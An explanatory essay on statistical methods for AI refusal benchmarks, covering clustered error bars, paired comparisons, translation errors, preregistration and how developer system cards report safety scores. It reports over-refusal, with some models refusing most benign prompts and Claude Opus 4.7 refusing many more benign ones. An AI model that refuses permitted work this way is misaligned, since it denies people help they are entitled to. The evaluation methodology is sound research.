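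Kimi, Claude, Grok and Gemini all refuse nearly every clearly harmful prompt, and Mistral refuses almost none, but the overall rates don't show this. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's public leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, nine models refuse at least 95% of the clearly harmful prompts, but their refusal rates for benign prompts range from 3% to 91%. *RefusalBench* treats the five responses to each prompt as independent, which makes its error bars too narrow, but no reasonable correction could close an 88-point gap.

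Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 show how a mixed group of prompts can make a change look like progress. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Opus 4.5 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, but both models refused every dual-use prompt. Compared with Opus 4.6, which was almost identical to 4.5, Opus 4.7 mostly refused another 23 prompts, 21 of them benign and two borderline. Weidener and colleagues note that these results describe Anthropic's service, which may include filters outside the model. A researcher using the service would see the same refusals whether they came from the model or from a filter.

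Even after separating the tiers, evaluators still have to decide which prompts a model should refuse. The benchmark measures how well a model distinguishes between prompts with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on prompts that call for refusal minus the rate on benign ones. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the model refuses both kinds at the same rate. The paper counts the dual-use prompts as the ones that call for refusal, while the leaderboard counts the 15 clearly harmful ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a J of 0.13 with the dual-use prompts, which is poor by the paper's standard, and 0.92 with the clearly harmful ones, which puts it third on the leaderboard.

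Both values come from the same model. They differ because each dual-use prompt names a dangerous protein but describes legitimate research, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model should help. The tester should decide how to treat such prompts before seeing any answers, and can put the disputed ones in a separate group so that they affect neither the refusal rate on harmful prompts nor the false refusal rate.

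### Translations that changed the request

Test sets labeled "harmful" can contain the same mixture. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each prompt was in MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. It rated 45 of them (14.3%) as benign or mostly harmless. One of these was a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card information.

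These prompts can make a sensible model look unsafe. If a judge counted every answer to the 45 prompts as a successful attack, a model that answered all of them and refused everything else would have an attack success rate of 14.3%. Zhang and colleagues measured rates from 2.3% to 28.1%, so an error of this size could matter a great deal. A language model made the harmlessness ratings, though, and people might rate some of the prompts differently.

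Translation adds another problem, because a translated prompt starts in the same cluster as its original on the assumption that it still makes the same request. Native speakers rated 945 of the translations. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so 11% had problems. Among the prompts with the most unusual results, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations. In one, a request to "hot-wire a car" became a request to warm a car, and in another, drugging someone's drink became stealing it. Answering the request about warming a car is harmless, but the seed record would show it as a failure in a cluster about car theft.

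Zhang and colleagues found these errors with a method that other testers could use. It borrows from the statistics of school exams, where a question is suspect if one group of students does worse on it than their general ability would predict. Their model for the log-odds of a safe response is

α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is the tested model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, and γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The remaining term, τ, is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. A large τ means that models fail on the translation more often than expected from the prompt and the language, so someone should read the translation.

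Most prompts with a large τ are not mistranslations. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although τ averaged 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme τ values. In 12, they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI, or wording that sounded less threatening in their language than in English. The other 18 had no such explanation and may be real failures.

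Models don't always handle English prompts best. Of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 had their highest failure rate in English. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of the English prompts but 18.8% of the Bengali ones, and a check for responses that had misunderstood the question changed these rates by less than one point. The count of 22 exaggerates how common this pattern is, because the 61 configurations are versions of only 16 models with different sampling settings, and the 22 include all 16 Grok configurations. Even so, a 70% refusal rate for a cluster of translations could reflect a weakness in English, a weakness in Bengali or a single bad translation. A table of refusals by language and seed would distinguish these cases.

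## Comparing models and reporting the result

X refuses more of the prompts in the invented test, but Y has the higher refusal rate when averaged over requests. Each lead is a difference between two uncertain rates, so a tester needs an error bar for that difference before saying which model did better.

### The error bar on a difference

When two models answer the same prompts, the tester should subtract their results prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for every model, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. Miller recommends this pairing wherever it is practicable, because it makes the error bar smaller without requiring more prompts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied 40 comparisons between small open-weight models on general benchmarks. An unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions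 as a paired one to detect the same gap.

For clustered prompts, Miller gives this standard error:

SE = √( Σ Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄) ) / N

The outer sum runs over the clusters, and i and j run over the prompts within a cluster. The value dᵢ is 1 if only X refuses prompt i, −1 if only Y does, and 0 if both models do the same. Its average, d̄, is X's lead of 0.025. For each cluster, the double sum equals the square of the cluster's total deviation, so the tester needs only the number of refusals per cluster:

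| Cluster | X's refusals minus Y's | Expected at a lead of 2.5 points | Deviation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: phishing | 15 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 144.0 |
| B: forgery | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| C: burglary | −3 | 0.50 | −3.50 | 12.3 |
| D: tracking | −4 | 0.25 | −4.25 | 18.1 |
| E: poisoning | −5 | 0.25 | −5.25 | 27.6 |

The squares add up to 202.9, so the standard error is √202.9 / 200, or 7.1 points. With only five clusters, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 2.78. The margin is then about 20 points, and the 95% interval runs from a 17-point lead for Y to a 22-point lead for X.

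Pairing barely reduces the standard error here. It is 7.1 points with pairing, and combining the two models' separate clustered standard errors (7.5 and 0.45 points) would have given 7.5. Y's refusal rate hardly changes from cluster to cluster, so the two models share little variation that pairing could remove.

The cluster-level calculation uses the five differences between the models' rates, which are 12.5 and 5 points in X's favour and 15, 40 and 50 points in Y's. On average, Y leads by 17.5 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 27.3 points. Dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of 12.2 points, and the margin is about 34 points. The interval therefore runs from a 16-point lead for X to a 51-point lead for Y. Neither model's lead is established, although the two averages seem to favour different models.

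A permutation test leads to the same conclusion with fewer assumptions. If the models were interchangeable, each cluster's difference would be as likely to favour X as Y. The tester can try all 32 combinations of signs for the five differences and count how often the average is at least 17.5 points from zero. This happens in 10 of them, so the p-value is 0.31. Even if Y had led in every cluster, the p-value would have been at least 2/32, or about 0.06.

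These intervals treat the five requests as a sample of harmful requests in general. If only these five matter, and the two models' answers are independent within each cluster, the standard error of Y's lead is 6.3 points and the interval runs from 5 to 30 points. Y is better on these five requests when they are weighted equally, but it is unclear whether it would also be better on others.

To answer that question, the tester needs about four times as many requests as the test has. Miller's sample-size formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ². With each request as one observation, a variance of 27.3² and a δ of 17.5, the formula gives 19 requests, or slightly more after allowing for the t distribution.

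### Comparing more than two models

A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, and some will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false winner in 19% of the simulations. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

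*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for such comparisons. The user supplies a table with one row per question and model, and the library returns the difference, a confidence interval and a p-value. It can run a sign-flip permutation test like the one above, and it corrects for multiple comparisons. A separate function, `cluster_ci`, calculates intervals by resampling whole clusters. The paired tests treat every row as a separate item, so a tester with related prompts should enter one average per cluster instead of 200 individual results.

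To demonstrate the library, Chandrahas re-analysed the accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The scores came from Meta's report on Llama 3 and ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Chandrahas corrected for comparing all 36 pairs of models with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

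Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant after the correction. They were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points wide, and one of them separated the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. An ordinary test of two proportions gives all three gaps an uncorrected p-value between about 0.02 and 0.03, so each would have counted as significant if tested on its own.

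Meta's report contains only averages, so Chandrahas created a list of 14,042 right and wrong answers for each model to match its average, then compared the lists without pairing. Chandrahas argues that three is an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps, because a paired test would be more sensitive. That is reasonable with respect to pairing, but the reconstructed answers are also independent. Real MMLU questions are grouped by subject, and a model's lead may be concentrated in a few subjects. Accounting for that could make more of the gaps non-significant.

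Kotawala examined the nine score gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. A gap counts as unresolved if the test has too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Treating all questions as independent left four gaps unresolved, and treating the 14 subjects as clusters left six. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have resolved. With subject clusters, resolving it would take 13,621 questions, more than the test contains, because the gap came mostly from particular subjects.

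The way the clusters were formed also changed the count:

| Clusters | Unresolved gaps |
|---|---|
| 14 random groups | 4 of 9 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 of 9 |
| 14 subjects | 6 of 9 |
| 4 levels of difficulty | 9 of 9 |

The difficulty levels are the least suitable of these for a safety test, because Kotawala derived them from the same ten models' scores. All these results concern general knowledge, and nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of refusal rates.

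Mandujano Reyes proposes a single mixed-effects model for any number of language models, with one random effect for each cluster and one for each question. This has a weakness for cases like X and Y, because the cluster effect is the same for every language model and cancels when the tester subtracts one model's score from another's. The method accounts for some requests being harder for every language model, but not for one model's lead over another changing from request to request.

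Mandujano Reyes's data fit this reading. In a comparison of six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, the full method gave a standard error of 1.30 points for the difference between two models, close to the 1.28 from a paired test that ignores clusters. If X's and Y's answers are independent, such a method would give a standard error of about 3.5 points for them, half what Miller's formula gives. Adding a random effect for each combination of model and cluster should fix the problem.

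### Keeping scores comparable over time

A tester who compares this year's model with last year's needs to use the same clusters for both. For example, X's developer might release a successor, X2, that refuses five of the ten poisoning prompts instead of three but otherwise behaves exactly like X. Meanwhile, the tester might switch to a new encoder that puts tracking and poisoning in the same cluster.

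| | Old clusters | New clusters |
|---|---|---|
| X | 65.5% | 73.1% |
| X2 | 69.5% | 75.6% |

Last year's report gave 65.5% for X, and this year's gives 75.6% for X2. The reported score rose by 10.1 points, but X2 improved on X by 4.0 points under the old clusters and 2.5 under the new ones, and the rest of the increase comes from regrouping the prompts.

To prevent this, the tester should freeze the assignments in a file that lists each prompt's identifier and cluster, give the file a version number, and publish it with the score. Anyone can then compute the cluster-level rate without running an encoder, even if the company that offers the encoder online withdraws it or updates it without notice. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, or might end up in training data, the published file can leave out their text and list only identifiers and clusters. The tester can also publish a cryptographic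 hash of the full file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

A tester who adds prompts needs a rule for assigning them to clusters. Rerunning the clustering on the enlarged test could move old prompts, since one new prompt may connect two clusters that used to be separate. It is safer to keep the old assignments, add each new prompt to the existing cluster it matches, and open a new cluster if it matches none. Even then, the score can change when the model has not. If the tester adds a sixth cluster of 40 prompts about bomb-making and X refuses them all, X's cluster-level rate rises from 65.5% to 71.3%. The report should therefore give the score on the original clusters and on the enlarged set, and both models should answer the new prompts.

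Recomputing an old score takes little work if the tester has kept the responses. The old refusal labels are enough to score a new clustering, and a new judge can relabel the old responses. If the tester kept only the counts per cluster, they can merge clusters but not split them. If they kept only the overall rate, they have to rerun the test on the old model, which is impossible once its developer has retired it. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their study of attack success rates because the existing logs were not detailed enough to re-analyse.

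Repeated comparisons also need a stricter standard of evidence, because a tester who looks for a winner after every release will eventually find one by chance. Kotawala calculated a threshold that stays valid however often the tester looks. On MMLU-Pro, it required 2.15 times as many questions as a single test. With the questions again treated as independent, five of the nine gaps were unresolved under this threshold, instead of four.

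### Choosing the clusters after seeing the scores

Small technical decisions about the clusters can change which model leads:

| Decision | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per request | 65.5% | 83.0% | Y by 17.5 |
| K-means with five clusters | 78.0% | 84.0% | Y by 6.0 |
| Phishing in one cluster, everything else in another | 84.4% | 84.4% | Tie |
| Drop clusters with fewer than 11 prompts | 85.8% | 85.0% | X by 0.8 |

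A tester who works for X's developer could try all four and publish the last. The tester would report a minimum cluster size of eleven, and no reader would find that suspicious. Even an honest tester who expects X to do well may take 65.5% as a sign that the clustering went wrong and adjust it until the result looks right.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment that tested whether language models' numerical estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, as people's do. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the handling of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias. Each new version takes seconds and costs pennies, and regrouping the prompts in a safety test costs even less.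 A researcher can therefore try many versions or groupings, and readers of the published paper won't be able to tell.

The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a timestamped analysis plan before collecting the results. For a clustered refusal test, the plan should contain the frozen cluster file, the rule for prompts that fit no cluster, the definition of a refusal, the choice of main score and the comparisons to be made. Researchers using Vaccaro's template are also asked to disclose their pilot tests. This matters here because a tester who has seen how a company's older models behave can predict which clusters will favour its next one.

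*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard, which is to register the protocol before the models it will be used on are released. The researchers developed their protocol on 14 existing models and registered it on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. They then applied it to six models released later, starting with Grok 4.20 as the main test, so nobody could have adjusted the protocol to those models' answers. A tester can likewise freeze clusters before the next model comes out.

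*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Gringras preregistered a study of six leading models, which tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a larger program that splits up tasks or calls tools. The plan listed 29 choices that could affect the results. The analysis recalculated the main result under 18 combinations of three of those choices, and under 384 combinations in a broader exploratory check. Using a keyword rule instead of the judge to identify refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

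A registered plan can still be wrong. After registering, Gringras discovered that one set of questions, meant to measure whether models flatter their users, tested factual recall instead. Gringras added a proper set in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a control. A tester who finds a faulty cluster can similarly publish the scores under the registered and corrected clusters side by side and explain the change.

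### A results table for X and Y

Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and clusters beside every score, with the standard error in parentheses, and adding the differences between models. A clustered refusal test also needs the details of the grouping. For the invented test, with invented clustering settings, the table could look like this:

| | X | Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (per cluster) | 200 (120, 40, 20, 10, 10) | same | |
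| Clusters | 5 | same | |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 1 | |
| Prompt-level rate (clustered SE) | 87.0% (7.5) | 84.5% (0.45) | +2.5 (7.1) |
| Cluster-level rate (SE) | 65.5% (13.3) | 83.0% (1.2) | −17.5 (12.2) |
| Lowest clusters | Poisoning 3 of 10, tracking 4 of 10 | Poisoning 8 of 10, tracking 8 of 10 | |
| Encoder | MiniLM | same | |
| Algorithm | Average linkage | same | |
| Similarity threshold | 0.85 | same | |
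| Cluster-level rate under other groupings | 65.5% to 78.0% | 83.0% to 84.0% | −17.5 to −6.0 |

The last row uses the alternative groupings that passed the check across encoders and algorithms. Y leads under all of them, so the choice of grouping affects the size of the cluster-level result but not its direction. The counts for the lowest clusters show that X's apparent weakness is based on 20 answers. Y's small standard errors need a footnote saying that there are few clusters. With a link to the cluster file and the refusals per prompt, readers could apply their own weights.

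### What developers publish

Developers' reports from 2026 contain only part of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update of ChatGPT's models, compares six models in eight categories such as hate, extremism and self-harm. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's policies, so it counts safe answers as well as refusals. The conversations are based on real use and were chosen because existing models handled them badly. The table gives one score per model and category, without the number of conversations, any grouping of similar ones or error bars.

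The rounded scores suggest how large the test is. In the hate category, every score is 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965. If each conversation either passes or fails, these values require at least 57 conversations, and the extremism scores require at least 53. These minimums would not hold if conversations could receive partial credit.

OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol performs comparably to the previous model in all categories except gore and sexual content, and defines "comparably" as no statistically significant difference. On extremism, Sol scored 0.906 and the previous model 0.943. With 53 independent conversations, the unpaired 95% interval for that difference would run from about 14 points worse to 6 points better, which is too wide to establish that the models are about equally safe. Gringras handled the same problem by registering a 2-point margin in advance and calling two conditions equivalent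 only if the data could rule out a larger difference.

OpenAI gives no overall score for these eight categories. Their equally weighted average fell from 94.2% for the previous model to 92.2% for Sol. Readers can't calculate an average over conversations because OpenAI doesn't report how many each category contains. Jin and colleagues disclosed more about their test of chemistry and biology questions. They reported how many groups of near-copies it contained and scored the models both by group and by individual question.

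OpenAI handles comparisons over time better. In its August card, it warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and data sets change, and it puts four older models in the same table as the new ones. It also notes that the older models' scores come from their latest versions, so a product name alone doesn't identify which version OpenAI tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for one test, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other language models wrote these prompts by trying to break earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Prompts from the same attacker may resemble one another, and OpenAI doesn't state in its description of the test whether the intervals allow for this. OpenAI revised some of its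 alignment tests later in September and published new scores for Astra on the revised versions.

Anthropic has reported a single overall rate, as with Claude Opus 4.1, where the rate rose from 97.27% to 98.76%. In an unpaired comparison, a gap of that size would be significant with about 670 independent prompts per model, or about 2,000 if the prompts were related and the design effect were 3. In its July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's safety as comparable to Opus 4.8's across several policy areas. As with OpenAI's use of the word, "comparable" is informative only if readers also know how large a difference the test could have detected.
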